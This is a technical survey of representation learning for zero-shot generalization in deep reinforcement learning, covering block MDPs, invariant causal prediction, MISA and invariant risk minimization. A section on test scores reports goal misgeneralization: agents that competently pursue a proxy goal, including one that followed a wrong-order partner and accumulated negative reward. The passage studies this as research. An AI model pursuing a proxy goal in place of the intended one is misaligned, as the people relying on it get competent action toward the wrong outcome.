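# Invariance and bisimulation representations for generalization in deep reinforcement learning

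## Why agents fail in new environments, and the block MDP model

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and adjusting it to collect more of a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network that often receives only a camera image or a game screen. The network turns each image into a vector, called a representation, and computes its actions from that vector. The representation tends to retain any detail that happened to help during training, including wallpaper and lighting, and an agent that depends on such details can fail when they change. Invariance methods and bisimulation methods are two families of remedies that train the representation to keep what is relevant to the reward and drop the rest, but they differ in how they determine what is relevant.

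In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kirk, Zhang and colleagues point out that much research tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. Policies produced this way do badly on slightly altered versions of that environment, and often fail when only the random seed that sets up the episode changes. The survey also warns that "better generalization" is not a well-posed aim without further assumptions, since a change that helps in some settings may hurt in others. Researchers therefore have to specify what may vary between training and deployment and what stays fixed. The block MDP formalizes the typical case described by Zhang, Lyle and colleagues in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020), in which someone moves a robot's sensors or the light in the room changes, while the physics of the room stays the same.

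### Policies, values and encoders

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition distribution $p(s' \mid s,a)$ over next states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return. The value function is the expected return from a given starting point:

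$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

A variant, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, also fixes the first action.

An agent that works from pixels receives an observation $x$ instead of the state $s$. Part of its network, the encoder $\phi$, maps $x$ to a representation $\phi(x)$. In the common actor-critic design, two other parts of the network use this representation: the actor computes the policy, and the critic estimates the value. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) notes that in complex tasks, reward alone often provides little signal for learning a good encoder. Many methods therefore add another loss that acts directly on the encoder.

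Two training algorithms recur in the experiments. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, *Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from fresh experience and clips its objective so that moving the policy far from the previous one in a single update brings no further improvement in the objective (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

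### The block MDP

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, gave the block MDP its name and formal definition. The environment has a finite set of hidden states $z$, which move according to $p(z' \mid z,a)$. At each step the present hidden state produces an observation through an emission distribution $q(x \mid z)$, and the agent receives only $x$. So far this is a partially observable process, in which one image might come from several hidden states. The block assumption removes that possibility:

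$$\operatorname{supp} q(\cdot \mid z_1) \cap \operatorname{supp} q(\cdot \mid z_2) = \emptyset \quad \text{whenever } z_1 \neq z_2.$$

In words, no observation can arise from two different hidden states. The observations fall into separate blocks, one per hidden state, and so there exists a perfect decoder $f^*$ that maps each observation back to the state behind it. The observations then form an MDP in their own right:

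$$P(x' \mid x,a) = q\big(x' \mid f^*(x')\big)\; p\big(f^*(x') \mid f^*(x),a\big).$$

In a block MDP, the current image determines the hidden state, that state transitions to the next, and a new image is drawn from the next state's block. The original formalism deals with exploration and has no rewards. Later versions add a reward that depends only on the hidden state and the action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent survey of the theory, uses this form and mentions relaxed variants in which the blocks need only be statistically distinguishable.

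For Du and colleagues the attraction was efficiency. An agent that learns the decoder can explore with a number of samples that grows with the number of hidden states and has no explicit dependence on the number of possible images, which may be infinite. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues put the same structure to a different use. They consider a family of environments, each with its own emission function $q_e$, that share one set of hidden states, one transition distribution and one reward function. The agent trains on a few members of the family and has to cope with the others. If it finds an encoder that recovers the hidden state under every $q_e$, a policy built on that encoder carries over. (Nothing guarantees that it can find one. Zhang and colleagues concede that the problem becomes arbitrarily hard when the environments have no observations in common, and they restrict themselves to emissions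 that overlap in structured ways.)

For example, a camera might film a simulated robot walking along a corridor, with a video playing on the wall behind it. The hidden state includes the robot's joint angles and velocities. A single frame does not show velocities, so the block assumption holds only if each observation is a short stack of consecutive frames. The assumption also requires that nothing pass in front of the robot and hide a leg. Otherwise, one image would fit several poses, possibly with different values, and the problem would be partially observable.

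In a block MDP, each observation depends only on the current hidden state. If the hidden state left out the video, each frame would have to be drawn at random at every step, like static on a screen. Real video frames follow one another, so the current frame has to be part of the hidden state. The definition allows this, but it adds states the task doesn't need. With 1,000 distinguishable robot states and a 500-frame video, there are 500,000 hidden states where 1,000 would be enough for the task, and the definition gives no way to tell which ones are unnecessary.

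### The exogenous block MDP

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, supplied the missing distinction. Their own example is an agent walking past a pond, with ducks, ripples and shifting sunlight in its field of view. An exogenous block MDP is a block MDP whose hidden state splits into two parts, $z = (s,\xi)$, that start independently and move independently:

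$$p(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a) = p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

Here $s$ is the task-relevant (endogenous) state. The noise $\xi$ may have rich dynamics of its own, but actions don't affect it and it doesn't affect $s$. The formal definition by Efroni and colleagues constrains only the initial distribution and the transitions, and the condition that $\xi$ is irrelevant to the task appears only in the surrounding text. Luo and colleagues include that condition in the model by making the reward a function $R(s,a)$. They also describe the ideal that an encoder should approximate, an oracle encoder $\phi^*$ that decodes $x$ into $(s,\xi)$ and then discards $\xi$.

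The split is easy to make for the filmed robot. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of control tasks with visual distractors, puts joint positions, velocities and goal location in $s$, and camera viewpoint, background and the robot's colour in $\xi$. The image can combine $s$ and $\xi$ in arbitrarily complex ways, as long as both can be recovered from it.

The factorization is a strong assumption. In the older model from *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent also has no control over the exogenous variables, but these may influence everything else. The transition is $p(\xi' \mid \xi)\,p(s' \mid s,\xi,a)$, and the reward may include a term that depends on $\xi$. Wind that pushes the robot fits this model but violates the exogenous block MDP. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*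 (2022) describes the exogenous block MDP as the stricter of the two. A bystander who steps back when the robot approaches also violates it, because the robot's state affects the background.

### Distractors, spurious features and proxy features

Papers on this subject use words such as "irrelevant", "spurious" and "distracting" almost interchangeably for features that an agent should ignore. These words cover at least three situations, which need different remedies. Suppose the robot in the corridor earns its reward by standing on a marker.

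The video on the wall is a distractor, unrelated to the reward in training or in any other environment. An agent can ignore it without losing any reward, and an agent that doesn't ignore it has fitted noise.

Suppose there is also a lamp that brightens as the robot nears the marker, strongly in one training corridor, weakly in another, and not at all in deployment. The lamp doesn't affect the reward, but its brightness predicts the reward in training, so an agent can do better there by following it. The training data contain evidence that this feature is spurious, because the strength of the correlation differs between corridors, but a learner that pools all the data and maximizes average return may never use that evidence.

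Finally, suppose the marker is at the far end of every training corridor. "Stand on the marker" and "go to the end" then always earn the same reward. Distance to the end is a proxy feature. It correlates with the reward throughout training, so comparing training corridors cannot reveal that the reward depends on the marker instead.

The exogenous block MDP covers distractors but not the lamp. If the noise $\xi$ starts and moves independently of $s$, and the policy ignores it, then $s$ and $\xi$ remain statistically independent at every step, so $\xi$ cannot predict the reward within one environment. The lamp breaks this factorization because it responds to the robot's position. It does fit the relaxed block MDP of Zhang and colleagues, where the noise $\eta$ in environment $e$ moves by $p_e(\eta' \mid s,\eta)$. This noise may track the state differently in each environment, but it must not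 affect the expected reward. The relaxed model therefore lets the block MDP framework handle spurious features, provided that the training environments differ in the right way. Zhang and colleagues use "spurious" for both the correlated variables of the relaxed model and the plain random noise of the original one, which merges the two problems.

Proxy features satisfy the assumptions and gain nothing from them. The end of the corridor is no part of the background. It belongs to $s$, together with the marker and the robot's own position, and the oracle encoder preserves all three. What the block MDP promises is that some encoder recovers $s$ from the image. Which function of $s$ the policy then pursues, in states that training never visited, is a separate matter. (It can get worse. In the states that training did visit, marker and corridor end coincide, so nothing there forces a learned encoder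 to keep the two apart.)

### What a test score can and cannot show

Zero-shot generalization means performance in unseen environments without further training. Kirk and colleagues formalize this with a context $c$, such as a level seed or a choice of background, that determines each environment. The agent trains on contexts from a set $C_{\text{train}}$, and its score is its expected return on $C_{\text{test}}$. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games, the training set is usually 200 levels and the test set is the full distribution of levels. Many papers also report the generalization gap, which is training return minus test return. A small gap alone does not show that an agent performs well, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have no gap.

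An agent can get a low test return because it stops doing anything sensible, which is a failure of capability, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formally defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when the reward in the new environment is low, but the agent's trajectories are more probable under the hypothesis that it is optimizing some reward function than under the hypothesis that it is an unoptimized policy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which provisionally means that a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Both definitions concern behaviour that fits one goal and not another, and neither requires the network to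 represent a goal internally.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. It was trained with a correct reward and learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and accumulated negative reward.

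The same fix may not work for both failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a biased model of the reward. If the environment model improves, the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A better encoder could plausibly have a similar effect, making an agent more capable in new surroundings without changing its goal.

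The usual benchmarks for representation methods would not reveal this. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply the concept needed to see why. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde{R}$ a proxy goal, a reward function that favours much the same behaviour in training and different behaviour in some new situations. A level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal,

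$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

and in such a level training never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. A handful of exceptions may not help much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin by which the optimizer may miss the best achievable return (with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1), then some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere still counts as a solution.

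A typical distractor benchmark trains the robot in front of some videos and tests it in front of others, so only $\xi$ changes. If the marker lay at the end of every training corridor, it lies at the end of every test corridor too. Every test level is then non-distinguishing, and an agent that heads for the end scores exactly as well as one that heads for the marker. The test can detect some goals built on the background, since an agent that had learned to walk towards a bright patch in the training videos would lose return on new ones. It can't detect goals built on $s$. Luo and colleagues criticize this style of evaluation for different reasons, because it relies mainly on returns and because testing only on unseen videos conflates robustness to noise with generalization. They add a direct measure of how well the encoder filters out distractions, but an agent with either goal could get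 a perfect score on it, because the oracle encoder keeps both the marker and the end of the corridor.

To tell the goals apart, an experimenter has to change the task-relevant state by moving the marker to the middle of the corridor, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in the game CoinRun. The return alone can't distinguish a capability failure from a misplaced goal, because a robot that falls over and a robot that walks past the marker to the far wall both score zero. The experimenter also has to look at the path each robot took.

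## Invariant causal prediction for block MDPs

To find out that the lamp is spurious, a learner has to keep the data from each training corridor separate and compare them. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical procedure for doing this. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed it for regression problems, such as predicting the activity of one gene from the activity of others. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to block MDPs.

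### Testing every subset of variables

Let $Y$ be a target variable and $X_1,\dots,X_p$ the candidate predictors, with data from several environments $e$. Peters and colleagues assume that some subset $S^*$ of the predictors determines $Y$ by the same rule everywhere:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F, \qquad \varepsilon^e \perp X^e_{S^*}.$$

The coefficients $\gamma^*$ are zero outside $S^*$. They and the noise distribution $F$ must be the same in every environment $e$, but the distribution of the predictors may change in any way. In a linear causal model without hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ (its parents) satisfy this assumption as long as no environment involves an intervention on $Y$ itself. An intervention is a change in how a variable gets its value. A do-intervention fixes the value, while a soft intervention might only change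 the variable's noise.

ICP tests each subset $S$ for invariance. In the faster of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose, a single regression on the pooled data yields residuals, and the subset fails if their mean or variance differs between environments. ICP then intersects all the subsets that passed:

$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

In the corridor, lamp brightness alone should fail the invariance test, because its relation to the reward differs between training corridors. The robot's and marker's positions pass together, with or without the lamp, because the lamp adds no information about the reward once both positions are known. Intersecting the two passing sets removes the lamp.

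If each test rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

The true set $S^*$ passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it does, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only variables in $S^*$. This guarantee does not require knowing which interventions produced the environments.

The guarantee limits false inclusions but not omissions. With a single environment, the empty set is trivially invariant, so ICP returns no variables. ICP can also miss parents of $Y$ when interventions on them leave the distribution of $Y$ unchanged. In one of the counterexamples from Peters and colleagues, $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$, where $X_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ have the same distribution. Setting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ to zero does not change the distribution of $Y$, so the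 empty set passes the invariance test even though $Y$ has two parents.

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give an exact formula for what ICP returns with unlimited data. They treat the environment as a node $E$ in the causal graph and write PA, CH and AN for parents, children and ancestors. If $E$ does not act on $Y$ directly, then

$$S_{\text{ICP}} = \mathrm{PA}_Y \cap \big(\mathrm{CH}_E \cup \mathrm{PA}(\mathrm{AN}_Y \cap \mathrm{CH}_E)\big).$$

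ICP therefore keeps a parent of $Y$ only if the environment changes it directly, or if it is also a parent of some ancestor of $Y$ that the environment changes. In one of their examples, the environment acts on $X_1$ and $X_2$, which influence $Y$ only through $X_3$. Both $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_3\}$ are invariant, but their intersection is empty, so ICP misses the direct cause $X_3$.

Peters and colleagues prove that ICP recovers every parent of $Y$ if, for instance, the data include a separate do-intervention on each other variable that sets it to a value other than its usual mean. Fewer interventions often suffice. An incomplete set of parents need not mislead a scientist, but an agent that discards every variable outside the set may lose something it needs in order to act.

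### Why the agent needs the reward's ancestors

Zhang and colleagues first consider observations that are lists of variables, some of which make up the hidden state while the rest are spurious. In addition to the block structure, they assume that the next values of any two variables are independent given the present observation, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable. The independence assumption is stronger than the Markov property. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis that revisits the method, gives the example of a Markov process that violates the assumption because two variables take their values from the same coin flip at every step.

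Let $S$ contain the variables on which the reward depends and all their ancestors. The main theorem is that the map $\phi_S(x) = [x]_S$, which keeps the variables in $S$ and drops the others, is a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment of the family. Two observations with the same $\phi_S$ therefore give the same reward and the same distribution over the next $\phi_S$ for every action, which makes the grouping a bisimulation. The proof uses the fact that $S$ contains the parents of all its members, so their next values depend on no variables outside $S$. A further assumption in the paper's appendix, that interventions fall outside $S$, keeps the dynamics of $S$ identical across environments.

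Cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, shows why the parents of the reward are not enough. The reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. An encoder that kept just these two would predict the immediate reward perfectly, but could not distinguish a pole at rest from one swinging through the same angle and about to fall. The velocities of the cart and pole don't enter the reward, but they affect the next position and angle, and therefore the return.

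Sets of variables larger than the ancestor set may work just as well in training. Keeping a spurious variable does no harm if it has the same value in every training environment, but the abstraction fails in a test environment that adds noise to that variable. The ancestor set, by contrast, works across the whole family of environments. An agent can identify it only if the spurious variables vary during training.

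### The linear algorithm on three variables

Zhang and colleagues call their method MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction. The linear version needs a store of past transitions, each with an environment label. It runs ICP with the reward as the target, then runs ICP again with the next value of each returned variable as the target, and continues until no new variables appear. With $n$ variables, each call uses the stricter threshold $\alpha/n$. (The printed pseudocode has a slip: it marks variables as finished before it has searched for their parents, so that, taken literally, it would stop at the parents of the reward.)

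The test system has three variables:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \varepsilon_1^e, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \varepsilon_2^e, \qquad x_3' = x_2 + \varepsilon_3^e,$$

and a reward that is linear in $x_1$ and $x_2$. The variable $x_3$ is a noisy copy of $x_2$ that arrives one step late. It carries information about the state but influences nothing. The three training environments apply soft interventions to the noise terms.

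Starting from the reward, ICP should return $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each depends only on its own previous value, so further calls should not add $x_3$, and the algorithm did return $\{x_1,x_2\}$. Zhang and colleagues then trained one linear predictor on these two variables and another on all three, and tested both in new environments that forced $x_3$ to fixed values. The two-variable predictor had zero generalization error. The three-variable predictor's error grew with the forced value because least squares had given $x_3$ some weight, and any nonzero weight produces an arbitrarily large error if $x_3$ moves far enough.

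This small success depends on interventions that the theorem rules out. The training environments perturb $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, which drive the reward's ancestors, but the theorem allows interventions only outside the ancestors. Dropping those interventions would not help. If the environments differed only in $x_3$ and the data came from a policy that ignored $x_3$, the reward would have the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set would pass the invariance test and ICP would return nothing. The formula from Mogensen and colleagues gives the same answer. Their alternative to ICP takes the union of all invariant sets that contain no smaller invariant set. It returns only ancestors and often finds more of them than ICP does, but here it would also return nothing, since the empty set would be the smallest invariant set.

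Lyle offers two ways to resolve the conflict. In the first, training includes interventions on the ancestors only to find the right variables, and the agent then learns its value function in environments that do form a block MDP. These interventions are difficult for the experimenter. Fixing a robot's joint, for example, changes the dynamics that the agent is supposed to learn, and intervening only on the starting state gives a single informative transition per episode. In the second, the environments include a do-intervention on every variable outside the ancestor set, and the algorithm returns the largest invariant set instead of the intersection. This seems to suit an agent better, since a leftover distractor usually does less harm than a missing velocity, but it gives up the intersection rule that protected ICP against false inclusions.

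### The nonlinear version

Pixels are not causal variables, so selecting a subset of them would not isolate the state. The nonlinear version of MISA learns an encoder instead. It divides the information in each observation between two encoders. All environments share one encoder, $\phi$, and a dynamics model $f_s$ that predicts its next output. Each environment also has an encoder $\psi^e$ and a dynamics model $f_\eta^e$ of its own. A decoder $D$ combines the two predictions into a prediction of the next image, and the loss is the squared error:

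$$J_D = \sum_e \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D(f_s(a,\phi(x)),\, f_\eta^e(a,\psi^e(x))) - x'\big)^2\Big].$$

A second loss, $J_R$, is the squared error of a shared reward model that works only from $\phi(x)$, the action and $\phi(x')$.

So far, nothing prevents $\phi$ from storing the background as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a classifier $C$ to predict the environment label from $\phi(x)$, and they train $\phi$ against it by rewarding high entropy $H$ in the classifier's output. Entropy is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. The full objective is

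$$J_{\text{ALL}} = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H\big(C(\phi(x))\big),$$

with weights $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ that the experimenter chooses. A background colour that differs between environments would give the label away if it stayed in $\phi$. The decoder still needs it to predict the next image, so training should move it into $\psi^e$.

The adversarial classifier enforces a different kind of invariance from ICP. ICP checks whether the target has the same distribution across environments given the chosen variables, whose own distribution may change freely. The classifier pushes the distribution of $\phi(x)$ itself to be the same in every environment. The shared dynamics and reward models do supply some pressure towards invariance in ICP's sense. The two requirements can conflict when the agent visits states at different rates in different environments. If the robot mostly falls over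 in one corridor and mostly walks in the other, posture predicts the corridor, so the adversarial term pushes $\phi$ to discard posture.

In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) identify this problem for policies whose actions depend on the observation. To address it, they replay the same action sequence in every training environment. When the dynamics are almost deterministic, the hidden states match step by step, so the encoder can align the corresponding observations without losing information about the state. Another loss keeps the encodings of different states apart, because an encoder with constant output would also align the observations perfectly. They found that these replays need to make up only about 15% of the data.

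### What the value bound covers

Zhang and colleagues bound the error in the agent's value estimates when it works with the learned model in place of the real environment. Let $J_R^\infty$ be the largest error of the reward model over all observations and actions. Let $J_D^\infty$ be the largest error of the dynamics model, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next representation (the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other). If the value function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the representation, then

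$$\big|Q^\pi(x,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(\phi(x),a)\big| \leq \frac{J_R^\infty + \gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar{Q}^\pi$ is the value in the learned model. In words, each step adds at most the reward error plus the discounted effect of landing in a slightly wrong place, and summing these contributions over all future steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this factor is 100. If $J_R^\infty$ and $L J_D^\infty$ are both 0.01, the value estimate can be off by about 2, on a scale that reaches 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

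Zhang and colleagues argue that estimating these errors is a regression problem, so the guarantee should improve with the total number of samples, not the number of environments. However, $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are worst-case errors over every observation, including observations from environments the agent has never visited, while training reduces average errors in the training environments. A second theorem bounds the model's error in a new environment by the training error plus $2L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the training and new environments' distributions of representations, where $L$ now limits how quickly the dynamics change with the representation. This partly justifies the adversarial term, which shrinks the corresponding distance between training environments, but experiments are needed to test whether it also shrinks the distance to a new environment.

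### Experiments with two training environments

The three experiments with the nonlinear method each used two training environments and ten random seeds. Zhang and colleagues report the results as learning curves with one standard error shaded.

Two of the experiments use Cheetah Run, a task from the DeepMind Control suite of physics simulations in which a two-legged body has to run. In the model-learning experiment, each training environment had its own randomly chosen background colour, and the learned dynamics models were evaluated by their error on two further colours. MISA had a lower error than the same method trained on one environment, which apparently kept the background in its representation. It also had a lower error than a model trained on the pooled data with nothing to encourage invariance, although pooling alone already helped. Another baseline, invariant risk minimization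 (IRM), penalizes a representation when the best predictor built on it differs between environments. Its error started much higher and fell slowly, but Zhang and colleagues found it "very brittle to tune in practice", so this result is little evidence of how well IRM can perform.

In the imitation experiment, an expert policy trained on the cheetah's joint readings supplied demonstrations filmed from two camera angles, and the learner had to predict the expert's actions from a third angle. Test error rose during training for every method, but it rose more slowly for MISA than for the single-environment and pooled baselines. The experiment measured prediction error, so it does not show how well the cheetah would run under the imitated policy.

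Only the last experiment trained a policy by reinforcement learning, and it did not use pixels. Lyle explains that during full reinforcement learning the policy may visit different states in different environments, especially early on, which makes the invariance objective harder to satisfy. The agent used SAC with a linear encoder to learn cart-pole swing-up, where it must first swing the pole upright. Its observation included an environment identifier and a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test. Gaussian noise on the original variable encouraged the agent to rely on the clean copy. MISA had a much smaller generalization gap than SAC on the pooled data, and a smaller one than SAC with an IRM penalty on the critic. SAC on the pooled data failed to generalize even without the added noise.

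Of the three, the cart-pole experiment is closest to the lamp example, because the copy tracks the task-relevant state with a strength that differs between environments. A plain background colour is much easier to handle because it never moves and carries no information about the cheetah. None of the three experiments tests the full setting that motivated the work, in which an agent learns a policy from reward using images with a moving or correlated background.

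### Where the assumptions break down

The number of subsets doubles with every additional variable, and 30 variables give about a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest stopping as soon as the empty set passes, capping the size of the subsets, or first screening the variables with a standard regression method, which weakens the guarantee to $1-2\alpha$. An efficient algorithm for the general case is unlikely, because *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments. Nonlinear MISA avoids the search by using gradient descent, but it loses ICP's statistical guarantee.

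Both versions need environment labels. ICP's guarantee still holds if two environments are merged, though it may then return fewer variables. A robot's recording of one long day has no obvious boundaries between environments. Peters and colleagues allow splitting such a recording by any variable that the target does not influence, such as one that precedes the target in time, but they leave open how much ICP can identify from the pieces. A poor split affects nonlinear MISA more directly, because the adversarial term can only remove what differs between the labelled groups. If a video played in the same way in both training corridors, the classifier could not use it to tell them apart, so the adversarial term would not remove it.

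The method also assumes that the differences between environments don't affect the reward or the task-relevant dynamics. Suppose one training corridor has a dry grey floor and the other a wet blue one. The robot needs the colour to adjust its gait, but the adversarial term pushes the encoder to discard it. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (2020) relaxes this assumption by giving each environment a parameter that its dynamics may depend on. In a new environment, the model updates only that parameter. In tests of 100-step predictions, averaged across ten environments, the model adapted much faster than a version without the bisimulation loss.

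Proxy features present a different problem. When the marker always stands at the end of the corridor, ICP accepts sets that contain either the marker's position or the corridor's end, so their intersection contains neither. This correctly reflects what the data can establish, but it leaves the agent with no feature that locates the goal. In nonlinear MISA, either feature is enough to keep the reward loss low, and the adversarial term does not favor the marker.

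### Later extensions

Han and colleagues tested their aligned encoder on a simulated robot arm that receives its goals as images, and report a 50% improvement over their baselines, which included augmentation and bisimulation methods. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies adversarial training to tasks with the same dynamics but different visuals, and reports significantly better zero-shot generalization than model-free learning from images. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) again considers observations made of separate variables, and builds an abstraction for each variable by using the fact that each may depend on only a few others.

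These works change the algorithm, so their results support the general idea of invariance across environments but do not replicate MISA's numbers. Lyle's thesis presents the same four experiments as the 2020 paper. In it, Lyle acknowledges that the method has not solved generalization to new environments in general, and leaves the problem of the shifting distribution of images during reinforcement learning to future work.

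## Invariant-risk objectives adapted to agents

ICP must search subsets of named variables, and nonlinear MISA avoids that search only by enforcing a different kind of invariance. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned ICP's basic idea into an objective that gradient descent can minimize on raw images. IRM was designed for supervised learning, where every input has a label, and several groups have since tried to adapt it to agents.

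### From a constraint to a gradient penalty

IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a last layer $w$ that works on $\Phi$'s output. The risk $R^e(w \circ \Phi)$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Standard training minimizes the total risk, and IRM adds a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

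The outer level of this problem optimizes the predictor's accuracy, while the inner level tests, in each environment separately, whether a different last layer would do better. Suppose $\Phi$ kept the lamp's brightness in place of the marker's position. The best last layer would then give the lamp more weight in the corridor where it tracks the marker closely, so no single $w$ would be best in both corridors and the constraint would exclude this $\Phi$. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint requires the average label given $\Phi(X)=h$ to be the same in every environment where $h$ occurs. ICP is stricter, since it requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment.

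Solving this exactly would mean finding the best last layer for every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The obvious choice, the distance between $w$ and each environment's best last layer, behaves badly. When $\Phi$ shrinks a spurious feature without removing it, the best last layer scales it back up, so the distance jumps just before the feature disappears. They use the slope of the risk at $w$ instead, which is zero if $w$ is already the best choice. One loophole remains, because shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ to match lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. They close it by fixing $w$ at 1, so that $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

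$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The penalty measures whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would reduce the error in environment $e$. The weight $\lambda$ balances it against accuracy, and $\lambda=0$ gives standard training.

### A regression with one causal and one spurious feature

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables:

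$$X_1 = \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an example in which a feature $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ causes a second feature $X_2$. $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1 in one training environment and 4 in the other (the paper uses 10 and 20). Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is 2/3 in the first environment and 8/9 in the second.

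Standard training favors $X_2$ over $X_1$ because $X_2$ gives a lower total error. With equal weight on the two environments, the best pooled coefficient on $X_2$ alone is 5/6, and the squared errors add up to about 1.7. Predicting from $X_1$ gives squared errors of 1 and 4, a total of 5.

To see what the penalty does, take any linear predictor $\hat{Y} = aX_1 + bX_2$. The slope inside the penalty is

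$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Y}(\hat{Y}-Y)\big] = 2\big[\sigma^2(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b) + b^2\big].$$

For $X_1$ alone ($a=1$, $b=0$), the slope is zero for every $\sigma^2$. For $X_2$ alone, it is $2b(3b-2)$ in the first environment and $2b(9b-8)$ in the second. For nonzero $b$, the first slope is zero only at $b=2/3$ and the second only at $b=8/9$, so every nonzero $b$ is penalized in at least one environment. At the pooled value $b=5/6$, the slopes are $+5/6$ and $-5/6$, so their squares sum to about 1.4.

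Any mixture of the two features is also penalized, because the slope can vanish at two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b=0$ and $a^2=a$. Only $X_1$ and the predictor that always outputs zero meet these conditions. The zero predictor has no penalty, but its total error is 10, so the risk term rules it out. The causal predictor, $X_1$, has the lowest total loss only if $\lambda$ is large enough. With $\lambda=1$, the best pooled mixture, $\tfrac27 X_1+\tfrac57 X_2$, has a total loss of about 2.2, compared with 5 for $X_1$.

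Accepting the extra training error makes the predictor robust to changes in $X_2$. If a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million, any predictor that gives it weight fails badly. ICP would not have found $X_1$ here, because the residuals of the causal regression have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. An adversarial classifier of the kind used in MISA would push the representation to drop $X_1$, because the distribution of $X_1$ also differs between environments.

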